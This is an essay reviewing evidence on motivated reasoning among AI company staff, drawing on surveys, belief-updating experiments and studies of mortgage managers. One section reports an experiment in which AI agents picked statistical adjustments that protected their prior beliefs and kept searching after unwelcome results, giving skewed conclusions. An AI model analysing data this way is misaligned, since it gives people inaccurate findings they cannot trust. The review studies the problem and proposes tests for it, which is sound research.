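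Most of the Anthropic staff expected US unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, ITHome reports, while most American workers expected it to be around 8% or lower. The rate was 4.2% at the time. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found that the link was about equally strong in each. Staff who were protecting their consciences could easily have believed in the technology while playing down the job losses, but they did not. They were more optimistic about their own employer. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 95% expected Anthropic's headcount to grow within a year. This may simply be right, since the company is growing fast and the question covered only the next year.

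Outsiders also have motives for their beliefs. A worker who believes that AI will never do her job has less to worry about. In another Anthropic survey, of about 9,700 Claude users, people with at least 15 years' experience thought AI could do about 10 percentage points less of their work than people in their first year did, according to The New Indian Express's *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most of their work within a year*. Respondents also worried more about their junior colleagues' jobs than about their own. Experienced people probably do have harder jobs, but if we suspect Anthropic's engineers of believing what suits them, we should suspect senior accountants too. Outsiders' motives may therefore explain some of the gap between 75% and 28%.

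The survey also treated the two groups differently. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for AI programmers, reports that the polling company Morning Consult drew the public sample from an opt-in online panel and weighted it to match the population. Anthropic polled its own staff without weighting their answers. The public could answer "don't know", and the analysis excluded the 12% to 21% who did, depending on the question. If 15% of the public had chosen that answer on the Nobel question, the 39% who expected a discovery would be 33% of everyone asked. Staff could skip a question but could not answer "don't know".

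Staff also knew that their employer was asking, so their answers may have been strategic. Public opinion was changing too, and when Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%. Still, none of these problems is nearly big enough to account for a 52-point gap. Whatever the reason, Anthropic's staff expect much faster progress than the public does, and it is too early to tell which group is closer to the truth.

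### Researchers in companies and universities

Staff at AI companies differ from the general public in both their stake in AI and their knowledge of it, so comparing the two groups' beliefs can't separate the effects of each. Comparing company researchers with university researchers partly avoids this problem, because both groups know the subject.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London compared the views of AI researchers with those of the public. In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses. Of these respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and the rest in industry or government. 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% in a separate survey of people in the UK.

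Company researchers were more likely than the others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, as one would expect if working for a company affected their views. They were also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry about AI (7% versus 4%) and slightly more likely to name jobs (9% versus 7%). Almost none named environmental damage, compared with 2% of university researchers.

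The question with the highest financial stakes was whether AI companies should need explicit permission from creators before training on their work. Among university researchers, 47% said they should, compared with 43% of industry researchers, a difference that was not statistically significant. If working for a company shifted people's beliefs towards its interests, this question should be one of the clearest places to see it. The result is fairly good evidence against a strong general effect, but it provides little evidence about the few companies that train the largest models, because "industry" here includes many firms that have never trained a large model.

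O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that their results support the idea that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it. Their evidence shows a wide range of opinion among researchers, but they compared researchers with the general public. Testing MacKenzie's certainty trough, which they cite, would have required comparing researchers with executives and investors.

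Non-response is a problem for every survey of this kind. O'Donovan and colleagues analysed responses from about 4.3% of the people they invited. If 20% of researchers are very worried about AI, and 6% of them reply to a survey about it but only 4% of the others do, the worried will make up 27% of the replies. The two-point difference in response rates raises the result by more than a third, and sending out more emails would not help. Weighting by age or country corrects this only if those things track how worried people are. The comparison between industry and universities has a further weakness, since researchers whose employers discourage them from talking to outsiders may be the least likely to reply.

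The makeup of a sample can also change the result, even when nobody refuses to answer. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed AI experts and the American public in 2024. WSOC-TV's *Everyday Americans are much more pessimistic about AI than the experts who work with it* reports that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years, against 17% of the public. Among the experts, 63% of men expected this but only 36% of women, which implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the figure for experts would have been about 50%, still far above the public's. A frontier developer's staff could likewise differ from the public partly because of who works in technology.

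### How the wording changes the answer

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by the research group AI Impacts, is the best-known attempt to find out what researchers expect. It asks published researchers for dates and probabilities, including the probability that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad. It had 2,778 respondents in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

O’Donovan and colleagues object to this approach. They argue that it treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain they are and how much they differ. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Their own survey asked people to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI, and about 3% wrote something about existential risk. In the AI Impacts survey, by contrast, roughly 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above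 10%, according to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

Both survey results could describe the same people. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe and a near certainty of misuse can reasonably name misuse as the greater worry. An open question that allows only one answer misses everyone's second choice, while a question that mentions extinction prompts people to consider a possibility they may rarely think about. Someone could therefore make the field look frightened or calm by choosing which survey to quote.

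Small changes in wording can greatly change survey answers. In the 2023 Expert Survey, researchers thought there was an even chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about machines taking over every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two answers should have been close. If a survey asked insiders about tasks and outsiders about occupations, their answers could differ by decades even if the two groups agreed completely.

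### Whether arguments change experts' minds

If outsiders worry less about AI because they have not heard the arguments, hearing them should make them worry more. Severin Field tested this on a small scale. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

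Safety researchers averaged 1.57 when asked whether people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The 0.3 difference between academics and industry could easily be chance, because Field's percentages and averages imply that only about 14 respondents worked in industry. Industry respondents were the least inclined to agree that safety work slows progress and wastes time, which is the opposite of what one would expect from their interests.

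The safety researchers clearly differed from everyone else, but there were only seven or eight of them. Most came from a fellowship for people who want to work on AI safety, which also funded the survey. They had chosen the field because they were worried, so their answers cannot show how working in it affects a person's beliefs.

Field found that people who knew less about safety research tended to be less concerned. Only 21% of respondents knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. It predicts that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation, because these help with almost any goal. Familiarity with the idea correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. But people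 who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the worry may have come first.

His experiment was a better test of this. Each person read one of four short passages, assigned at random. One, by the leading AI researcher Stuart Russell, explained why AI might not do what people want. Another, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, gave a more dramatic account of the near future. The third was Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article that did not mention human extinction. Afterwards people rated the same nine statements again.

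Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the alarming passages raised it little more than the WIRED article did. Field thinks this shows that people hold settled worldviews and may get defensive about them. That may be right, but only 87 people finished the readings, about 22 for each passage, and a few minutes' reading is a weak test of a view someone has held for years. A well-informed sceptic who already knew the arguments would also have been unmoved. The experiment gives a little evidence against the idea that experts disagree only out of ignorance, and almost none about whether they are reasoning badly.

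### What the surveys leave out

These surveys are reasonably good evidence that people close to frontier AI expect more from it than most others do. Interest in the subject and experience of using AI probably explain a good part of the difference, and private information could explain more. Parekh reports that more than two dozen people told Axios in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their companies can safely release their most capable internal models. Outsiders have not seen those models. Motivated reasoning could also contribute to the difference, but none of the surveys isolates it.

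These comparisons contain almost nothing about the case for building AI. According to *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic surveyed its staff on what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, how much it will do by itself, how productive it will make them, and how long displaced workers will take to find new jobs. The survey did not cover whether rivals would build the same technology without Anthropic, whether Anthropic is more careful than they are, or whether the company's presence speeds up the race. Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger both expect AI to become extremely powerful, but one resigned and the other stayed.

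They disagree about something closer to what another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that week. He said developers continue because of "commercial incentives and a belief that they are in a race" with less responsible developers, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). A useful survey would show how many staff hold that belief, how strongly they hold it, and whether equally informed people elsewhere share it.

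The closest to such a question is in the University College London survey, in which 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were much more likely to say that AI should be developed as fast as possible. They may have concluded that there was no point in delaying something that would happen anyway, or they may have wanted fast development and found it comforting to think that nobody could prevent it, which would be motivated reasoning. A single survey cannot show which belief came first. Believing that artificial general intelligence is inevitable is also very different from believing that one particular company should build it.

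A survey could address that claim directly by asking staff at every frontier developer, and academics who study them, whether the risk of catastrophe would rise or fall if a named company closed tomorrow, and by how much. It should ask about every company, so that staff rate their own employer and its rivals in the same words and any conflict between their claims is easy to see.

### Following people into and out of jobs

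Even with better questions, a survey taken at one time cannot distinguish a job's effect on people's beliefs from the beliefs they already held when they took it. Researchers would need to survey the same people before and after they join. Nobody seems to have done this at a frontier developer, although it would not be especially difficult.

Suppose a university asks everyone who reaches the final interview at an AI company how confident they are, from 0 to 100, that the company lowers the risk of catastrophe. They answer before they know whether they have the job. Candidates who are later hired average 70, and those who are rejected average 68. Similar engineers who never applied are asked the same question and average 40. A year later, the average has risen to 82 among the recruits and 71 among the rejected candidates, but is still 40 among the engineers who never applied.

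The recruits are now 42 points above the engineers who never applied. Thirty of those points were there before anyone started work, so they come from selection. The rejected candidates rose by three points without joining, perhaps because applicants closely follow public news about the company. The job seems to have added the remaining nine points. If individual changes typically varied by about 25 points, the university would need roughly 120 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect that size.

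A university should run the poll because applicants have a reason to flatter a company that might see their answers. It would also have to account for the effect of rejection, since rejected applicants may think worse of the company, which would make the effect of joining look larger than it is. Candidates who declined an offer would make a useful second comparison, although they may already have had doubts about the company.

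The nine points could still come from information, motive or the influence of colleagues. People who leave can help separate these explanations. A former employee remembers what she learned, but no longer depends on the company for her salary or her friends. Her confidence in the company should mostly survive her departure if it came from what she saw there, and fade if it depended on her position. Many people leave because they have already changed their minds, so the most informative people to study would be those who left for an unrelated reason, such as a partner's new job in another city. Researchers would also need to know whether these former employees had kept their shares, which would give them a continuing financial interest in the company.

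People who move between frontier developers offer a cleaner test because they know both companies from the inside. If an engineer thought OpenAI was more careful than Anthropic, moved to Anthropic for a higher salary and thought the reverse by the end of the year, and people who moved the other way changed their minds in the opposite direction, information would be a poor explanation. Both groups would have seen the same two companies, yet each would have come to favour its current employer.

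Both companies have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could show how inside information affects the beliefs of people with no stake in the company. The evaluators will see some of what employees see, but an independent organisation will pay them. If they come to share the employees' opinion of the company, the inside information probably supports it. If their expectations of AI rise to match the employees' but their opinion of the company does not, the employees' loyalty needs another explanation. Evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to speak well of the company, so researchers should poll them in private.

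Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", which is a small hint about how beliefs change inside these companies. Senior people generally own more shares and have more of their reputation at stake, so if those interests were making people complacent about the danger, he should have noticed less concern among them. But this is one person's impression, and the pattern could have other explanations. Senior staff have seen more of the evidence, and many of Anthropic's joined early because they were already worried. His remark is also about how dangerous AI is, so it doesn't show whether senior people are surer that their company should be building it.

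Existing panels could provide some of the missing evidence at little cost. *Introducing LEAP* describes one that repeatedly asks a group of AI experts for forecasts over several years. Some members will presumably join or leave AI companies in that time. If the panel recorded each person's employer and shareholdings, researchers could compare members' forecasts before and after a move with those of members who stayed put. The organisers would have to word the questions carefully. A reader complained that one question asked members to predict what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each of several scenarios, and that the report then presented their answers as the probabilities of those scenarios. Someone who was 51% sure that 30% of the panel would choose a scenario might answer 30%. That answer is a forecast of other experts' opinions, so it could change when a member moves to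 a job with new colleagues, even if the member's own view of AI has not.

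## Testing experimentally for bias in weighing evidence

Experiments, unlike surveys, can control what evidence people see. But that control alone is not enough to detect bias, because two unbiased people can rightly trust the same evidence to different degrees.

Suppose a report claims that a company's newest model deceives its users. One researcher already thought this was 80% likely, and another thought it was 20% likely. Neither knows whether the report comes from a careful team, whose findings are right 90% of the time, or a careless one, whose findings are right half the time. Both initially think the report is equally likely to come from either team.

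The first researcher expects a careful team to report deception 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and a careless one to report it 50% of the time. After reading the report, she should put the chance that the team was careful at 60%. The second researcher expects a careful team to report deception only 26% of the time, so he should put that chance at 34%. He has reasoned correctly, even though he trusts the report much less than she does and may work for the company concerned.

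Druckman and McGrath raised this problem in 2019. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue that it often undermines two standard kinds of experiment. In one, experimenters describe the same methods to all readers but vary the conclusion, so that it suits some and not others. In the other, they tell readers that either their own side or the opposing side endorses a piece of information. Both designs change more than whether the information suits the reader, because a different conclusion may also be more surprising and a different endorser may be more credible.

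Showing Anthropic's staff the same criticism under a colleague's name and under an outsider's name would have this weakness too. If they took the colleague more seriously, they might be protecting the group, or they might reasonably think a colleague knows more.

### Messages that should change nothing

The economist Michael Thaler found a way round the problem. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, sent people messages from which an unbiased person would learn nothing, then checked whether they trusted the welcome ones more. The experiment had three steps:

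1. The subject answers a factual question with her median guess, the number she thinks the truth is equally likely to be above or below.
2. A computer tells her that the truth is above her guess, or that it is below. The message comes at random from one of two sources, "True News", which is always right, or "Fake News", which is always wrong.
3. Without learning which source sent the message, she estimates the chance that it was True News.

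In one question, Thaler told participants that the American murder rate was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked them for the rate in 2016, which was 53. Thaler assumed that Republicans would like the 2016 number to be higher and Democrats would like it to be lower.

Suppose a subject's median guess is 50. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the truth is higher, so she expects True News to send "above 50" half the time. Fake News sends "above 50" whenever the truth is lower, which she also expects half the time. The message is equally likely to come from either source (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it should not change her opinion of its source. The same is true of "below 50". If she started out thinking each source equally likely, she should rate either message 50% likely to be true.

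This works only because the message refers to her median. If she were 80% sure that the truth was above 45, she would be right to rate "above 45" as 80% likely and "below 45" as 20% likely. Her existing beliefs would then look like bias, as they do in the experiments that Tappin and colleagues criticise.

Thaler expresses the idea as a sum, using log odds (the logarithm of the odds that the message is true):

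log odds after the message = log odds before + log(likelihood ratio) + φ × motive

Here "motive" is how much the person would like the message to be true, and φ is how much her wishes affect her reasoning, which is zero for an unbiased person. The experiment makes the likelihood ratio 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so any difference between the ratings of welcome and unwelcome messages should come from the last term. Being slow to change one's mind would not produce a difference, because it affects changes in both directions equally.

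The main experiment took place in June 2018 with Americans recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs. Of these, 987 passed the attention checks, and the main results come from the 897 who preferred one party to the other. More accurate answers gave participants a better chance of a $10 bonus.

On average, participants rated messages that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that went against it. Their ratings of messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. The gap was clear on eight of the nine political topics and larger among strong partisans. Thaler found the same pattern in a new sample a year later.

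Subjects also trusted false messages on political topics 6 points more than true ones. Their first guesses tended to err in their party's favor, so false messages, which pushed them further from the truth, were often the ones they wanted to hear.

When Thaler asked half of the subjects to guess again, they were more likely to follow a message that suited their party. This suggests that they were saying what they believed rather than making a political point, because people who had already given a partisan answer would have had no reason to do this. It is harder to rule out that seeing a message made subjects think again and remember facts that favoured their party. They spent about 15 seconds on both welcome and unwelcome messages, but that does not show what they were thinking about.

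### An invented test of an AI company's staff

Suppose an outside researcher and an engineer at an AI company agree on a written definition of "serious incident", and the researcher asks her how many the company's models caused last year. Her median guess is 40. She rates "fewer than 40" as 62% likely to be true and "more than 40" as 41% likely. An unbiased person would give both the same rating, so the 21-point gap suggests that she is more willing to believe good news about her employer.

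Ratings of 62% and 41% correspond to odds of about 1.63 to 1 and 0.69 to 1, so the first odds are about 2.35 times the second. If her wishes affect both ratings equally, she treats the welcome message as though it came with extra evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, and discounts the unwelcome one by the same factor. The corresponding figure for Thaler's subjects is about 1.2. A factor of 1.5 makes little difference to one message, but applied to ten welcome reports in a row, it would multiply her odds by almost 60.

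However, an unbiased engineer could produce the whole gap if 40 is not her median. The number of incidents cannot fall below zero, but it could be very high if the company has missed many of them. An engineer who thinks the number is probably in the thirties but could be 200 might give her average, which the small chance of a very high number pulls above her median. If she thinks there is a 62% chance of fewer than 40 incidents, she should rate "fewer than 40" as 62% likely and "more than 40" as 38% likely, which is a 24-point gap without any bias.

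Thaler checked for this by looking at the guesses exactly halfway between the subject's own upper and lower bounds. These were about a third of the total, and they showed a similar gap. A researcher at an AI company could also ask the engineer whether she would rather bet on more than 40 incidents or fewer, and adjust the number until she had no preference.

Two ratings from one person could also differ by chance, and if she saw both messages about the same question, she would realise that one had to be false. Each person should therefore see only one message per question, and the researcher should compare averages over many people and questions. The answers should also be anonymous.

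Even if the gap were real, the experimenter would have to find its cause. An engineer may want few incidents because she is loyal to her employer, while a safety researcher may want many because they justify his team's budget. Asking a rival's staff about the same company would help. If loyalty is the cause, the rival's staff should be more willing to believe that the company had more incidents than they guessed.

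The test also requires a question with a known numerical answer, so it cannot directly show whether staff are biased about whether their company lowers the risk of catastrophe. It could test for bias on narrower questions that form part of the case for building AI, such as how often a rival's models fail a particular safety test. Bias about the rival's failures would be a reason to suspect bias about the larger question, but not proof of it.

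Nobody appears to have published an experiment like this on AI company staff. Field randomly assigned readings to AI researchers to test whether arguments changed their minds, but did not test whether the researchers weigh welcome and unwelcome evidence equally.

### Whether numerical skill makes bias worse

AI researchers are unusually good with numbers. Dan Kahan and colleagues reported an experiment in which numerical skill seemed to make political bias worse, an effect they called motivated numeracy.

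Researchers gave people a small table of results from an invented study. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example. Among cities with gun control, crime rose in 223 and fell in 75. Among cities without it, crime rose in 107 and fell in 21. Crime therefore rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without it, so these figures favour gun control. Many people wrongly compare 223 with 107 instead of comparing the proportions, and conclude that gun control increases crime.

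Kahan and colleagues showed some subjects a table about gun control and others one about a skin cream, and randomly varied which answer was correct. Subjects with better numerical skills did better on the skin cream problem. They also did better on the gun control problem when the correct answer suited their politics, but not when it didn't. The most numerate subjects therefore disagreed most about what the gun control tables showed, perhaps because they were using their skill to defend their side.

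This finding has held up poorly. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one successful replication by an independent team, in Australia, along with six failed replications and three with mixed results. Kahan and a colleague had argued that the failed replications might have used samples that were too small or did not represent ordinary Americans. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore tested a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, twice as many as in the original study, after one of the original researchers had agreed that the sample was suitable. Their test covered gun control and four other divisive topics.

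People were 9 points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numerical skill helped just as much when the answer did not suit them. On gun control itself, more numerate people showed, if anything, less bias. People with below-average numeracy were 19 points better at reading results they liked, compared with 2 points for those above average, though this difference between the groups could be due to chance.

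Stagnaro and colleagues also asked people what they already believed about each policy's effects. Controlling for those beliefs reduced the effect of political identity only slightly, from 9 points to 8. This makes it less likely that people were simply trusting what they already knew, though a few survey questions cannot capture everything someone knows about gun control.

*Motivated reasoning about climate change* found that more numerate people were better at telling two invented studies apart, but it could not determine whether numeracy changed how strongly people favoured the study they agreed with. On this evidence, we should not assume that clever people at AI companies are especially prone to bias. We also should not assume that their skill protects them, because political bias persisted among Americans in general even though the numerate made fewer mistakes.

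### What happened when politicians got more evidence

In late 2014, political scientists gave similar problems to Danish city councillors, who decide whether public bodies or private firms should run local services. They invited all 2,445 councillors in the country, and 954 replied. The councillors read a table of invented figures on how many parents were satisfied with each of two schools, and had to say which school did better. The table gave only raw numbers, but these worked out to 84% of parents satisfied with one school and 75% with the other, so there was one right answer.

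When the researchers called the schools A and B, about three-quarters of councillors answered correctly, whatever they thought about privatisation. When they called one school public and the other private, the councillors' answers depended heavily on those opinions. In this experiment and a matching one on road maintenance, an estimated 84% to 98% of the councillors who most liked the result read it correctly, compared with 38% to 61% of those who most disliked it. In one of the four comparisons, which was about roads, the apparent effect of their opinions could have been due to chance. Ordinary Danes showed the same bias about schools but not about roads.

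The researchers then tested whether more evidence would help. Councillors compared public and private rehabilitation services for one, three or five types of injury. In each comparison, one provider did better for every injury, with a success rate of about 83% against 75%. When councillors saw only one type of injury and the private provider did better, those whose opinions fitted the result were 28 percentage points more likely to read it correctly than those whose opinions did not. With five types, the gap was 50 points.

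With the extra evidence, the gap grew mainly because councillors who liked the result became better at reading it, while those who disliked it barely got better or worse. The gap grew by a similar amount when the public provider was ahead, but that increase could have been due to chance. If AI policy makers behave the same way, giving them a longer report on AI risk may help those who already agree with it more than those who do not.

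Prior beliefs could still partly explain these results. A councillor who knew of several bad private schools could reasonably doubt a table that favoured one. But the researchers asked which school did better according to the figures provided, and a councillor could answer that correctly while doubting the figures. Some councillors may instead have answered which kind of school they thought was better in general.

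Another experiment, on care for the elderly, involved 889 councillors. The researchers told some of them in advance that they would have to write an argument for their answer, suitable for discussion with someone who disagreed. Without this requirement, councillors had an estimated 92% chance of reading the figures correctly when the result fully suited their opinions and a 57% chance when it did not. With the requirement, the chances were 98% and 44%, so it widened the gap from 35 points to 54.

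The same requirement narrowed the gap among members of the public from 51 points to 34, though this could have been due to chance. A real narrowing would fit Philip Tetlock's findings on advance warnings of scrutiny, but the requirement widened the gap among the politicians.

Experience in office may explain why. The requirement made councillors more biased if they had served for at least five years, but had no effect on those elected the year before. Experienced councillors also tended to cite the satisfaction figures when they liked them and raise other considerations when they did not. They may have learned to treat a request for reasons as a request to defend their position. A chief executive who has spent years defending a company's strategy in public might do the same, although nobody seems to have tested this.

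### Reading the evidence before choosing a side

The councillors had to argue with an imagined opponent as well as weigh the figures, and arguing may itself produce bias. Little and Nunnari (2025) tested this in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* by varying the order in which Americans received information about real ballot proposals. The order should not affect an unbiased person's final beliefs, but someone who learns early which conclusion they want may interpret later information in its favour.

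In the first study, people learned which party's politicians supported a proposal either before or after they read reasons for and against it. Support from their own party influenced them strongly, but no more so when they learned of it first. Little and Nunnari therefore found no sign that party loyalty had distorted how people read the reasons.

In the second study, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Some learned their side before reading the evidence, and others learned it afterwards. People arguing for the proposal were more likely to say they would vote for it than people arguing against it, by about 7% if they learned their side afterwards and nearly 12% if they knew from the start. The researchers also asked for people's opinions after each piece of evidence, and used the answers to estimate that biased reading of the evidence explained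 about half of the effect of knowing early.

They criticise experiments like Thaler's because people seldom receive messages comparing the truth with their own median guess. Their own evidence was more realistic, but they chose proposals with supporters and opponents in both parties, so subjects may have had little party loyalty at stake. Thaler chose topics on which the parties are bitterly divided. Party loyalty could easily bias people's reasoning about climate change without affecting how they read about an obscure ballot proposal.

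If the effect in the second study carries over to safety cases, a team that knows before it sees the test results that it must argue for safety will find them more reassuring than it should. A developer could reduce the problem by having staff read the results and record their opinions before it assigns anyone to argue that the model is safe or to challenge that argument.

### AI agents that protect what they already believe

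AI developers now delegate some of their analysis to AI agents, which can write code, choose statistical methods and draw conclusions with little supervision. An agent has no salary or shares to protect, so developers might hope it will weigh evidence more evenly than an employee would. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four agents the same data under different descriptions to test whether the description affected their conclusions.

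The study, from August, first measured the agents' beliefs by repeatedly asking them which of two claims was more likely. All four rated alcohol as much more likely than COVID-19 vaccination to cause cancer of the pharynx, part of the throat. The agents then analysed 20,000 invented medical records to decide whether an exposure caused this cancer. Yang kept the numbers the same but described the exposure as alcohol, vaccination or just "Exposure X".

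In these records, the exposure really did multiply the odds of cancer by about 1.8 to 1.9. But an agent could make the estimated harm shrink or disappear by adjusting for medical visits and medicines recorded after the exposure. Adjusting for these was a mistake because it could remove part of the effect the agent was supposed to measure.

Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 consistently found harm when the exposure was described as alcohol, but usually not when it was described as vaccination. GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusion did not change with the description. Yang ran similar tests on election fraud and military forecasts, for a total of 1,800 runs. Agents' conclusions again tended to follow their earlier beliefs. For example, they estimated more fraud when the same voting data was described as coming from Venezuela than from the United States.

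An unbiased analyst could also treat vaccines and alcohol differently, since there are good reasons to doubt that a vaccine causes throat cancer. So Yang created a second set of records in which the exposure was harmless and the same mistaken adjustment made it look harmful. An agent that sincerely thought this adjustment was right for vaccine data should have kept using it.

In the first set of records, Claude Opus 4.8 based its final answer on the mistaken adjustment in 66% of vaccine runs and 6% of alcohol runs. In the second set, where the adjustment would have made the vaccine look dangerous, it never used the adjustment. GLM-5.2 used it in 72% of vaccine runs and 40% of alcohol runs in the first set, and in none of the vaccine runs and 20% of alcohol runs in the second. Gemini showed a weaker version of the same pattern. These agents seem to have chosen methods partly based on whether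 the result matched what they already believed.

The agents also searched longer after an unwelcome result. In the first set of records, Claude ran an average of 4.5 more commands after the correct analysis if the exposure was vaccination, but only 1.1 if it was alcohol.

Yang considers this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, but uses the term to mean protecting an existing belief, which does not have to involve a wish. Developers may have trained their models to be especially wary of claims that vaccines are dangerous, which could have a similar effect to a wish, but we cannot tell from the experiment whether this happened. The data were also invented, and nobody questioned the agents' methods while they worked, though a competent supervisor might have.

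None of the tasks concerned AI companies, so the results do not show whether Claude would be lenient towards Anthropic, or GPT towards OpenAI. A developer could test this by giving agents identical incident records labelled as coming from its own model, a rival's model or "model X". It should first measure the agents' beliefs about each company, as Yang did for vaccines and alcohol.

Clearer instructions reduced the bias but did not remove it. GLM-5.2 originally found harm in 100% of alcohol runs and 12% of vaccine runs, a gap of 88 points. The gap fell to 72 points when Yang specified which effect to estimate, and to 54 when the instructions also made clear which measurements came after the exposure. GPT-5.6 Sol often applied one fixed rule regardless of the early results. People can do something similar by writing down how they will analyse the data before they see it.

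Hiding the labels may work better still, since the Danish councillors' opinions stopped affecting their judgments when the schools were labelled only A and B. A blind comparison of two developers' safety records would have to leave out samples of the models' writing as well as the companies' names, because an experienced analyst might recognise a model's style.

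## Checking stated beliefs against costly choices

Thaler's subjects could improve their chance of a $10 bonus by answering accurately. People have much stronger reasons to be right when they buy a house or choose a job, and these choices can reveal beliefs they would not admit to a researcher. If a trader tells clients that house prices are safe while selling his own home, he probably does not believe this. Costly choices are most useful for detecting strategic speech, because someone who only pretends to hold a belief has no reason to lose money on it.

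### Mortgage managers and their own homes

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, used this method to test whether the people who turned American mortgages into securities knew that house prices were about to crash. After the crash, many people assumed that Wall Street had seen it coming and kept selling anyway. Bénabou's example of mortgage managers who bought homes at the peak comes from their paper.

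The researchers chose 400 middle managers who created mortgage securities or invested in them, using the public registration list for the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. They compared them with 400 analysts who covered large companies outside housebuilding and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. They used public records to trace the homes each person bought and sold between 2000 and 2010. The analysts were the more useful comparison because they worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, but had no special knowledge of housing.

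Managers who foresaw the crash should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more. In 2005, the managers sold 2.4 homes per 100 homeowners without replacing them, compared with 4.4 for the analysts and 6.0 for the lawyers. The managers also bought about 12 second homes or more expensive replacements per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. After adjusting for age and whether people already owned several homes, the difference in purchases between managers and analysts was statistically significant, but the difference between managers and lawyers was not.

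The managers did no better on two further tests. If they had expected their bonuses to end, they should have bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes, but the average purchase price rose slightly, from 3.2 times income before the boom to 3.4 times during it. Cheng and colleagues also estimated the return on each person's homes and cash over the whole period, and the managers' return was 4.5 percentage points below the analysts'. The managers' own buying and selling accounted for 2.7 points of that gap.

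People who sold mortgage securities did worse with their own homes than people who invested in those securities, even though the sellers are usually suspected of knowing the truth. Managers at firms that fared badly in the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers, also did worse with their homes than managers at firms that came through it well.

These results point to sincere error more than to deceit. If the managers had secretly expected a crash while selling securities, they could have protected their families by renting or by staying where they were. Instead, they made much the same bet on housing with their own homes as they did at work.

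A sincere error can still be motivated, and the study cannot establish whether this one was. Cheng and colleagues accept that someone who reasoned perfectly from the information available might have missed the bubble, but that would not explain why the managers did worse than the analysts. The managers' jobs may have made them too optimistic, or optimists about housing may have chosen those jobs. Their incomes also seem to have risen faster than the analysts' during the boom, which could have led them to buy more housing regardless of what they thought about prices.

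In a preliminary draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that property lawyers had done better with their homes than the managers. If so, people who knew the market but did not package mortgages judged it better, which makes the managers' stake a more likely reason for their mistake. The draft's result deserves less weight because the lawyers in the published comparison all worked outside property.

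The researchers could not see whether managers had protected themselves in other ways, such as betting against housebuilders' shares. Home purchases also show what someone thinks about house prices in general but reveal little about their view of a particular batch of loans. Lawsuits later uncovered emails in which people who issued mortgage securities called them garbage. A manager could therefore have been sincerely wrong about the market and still have lied to clients about the product. Similarly, staff at an AI company could be sincere in what they say about the dangers of AI while being evasive about their own safeguards.

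### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he considered the more cautious of the two. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he said he was leaving the industry altogether.

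Coxon tried to explain why people who think AI could kill everyone continue to build it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him saying that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff do understand them, he wrote, but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think nobody else would act responsibly, an argument for building AI that he had stopped believing.

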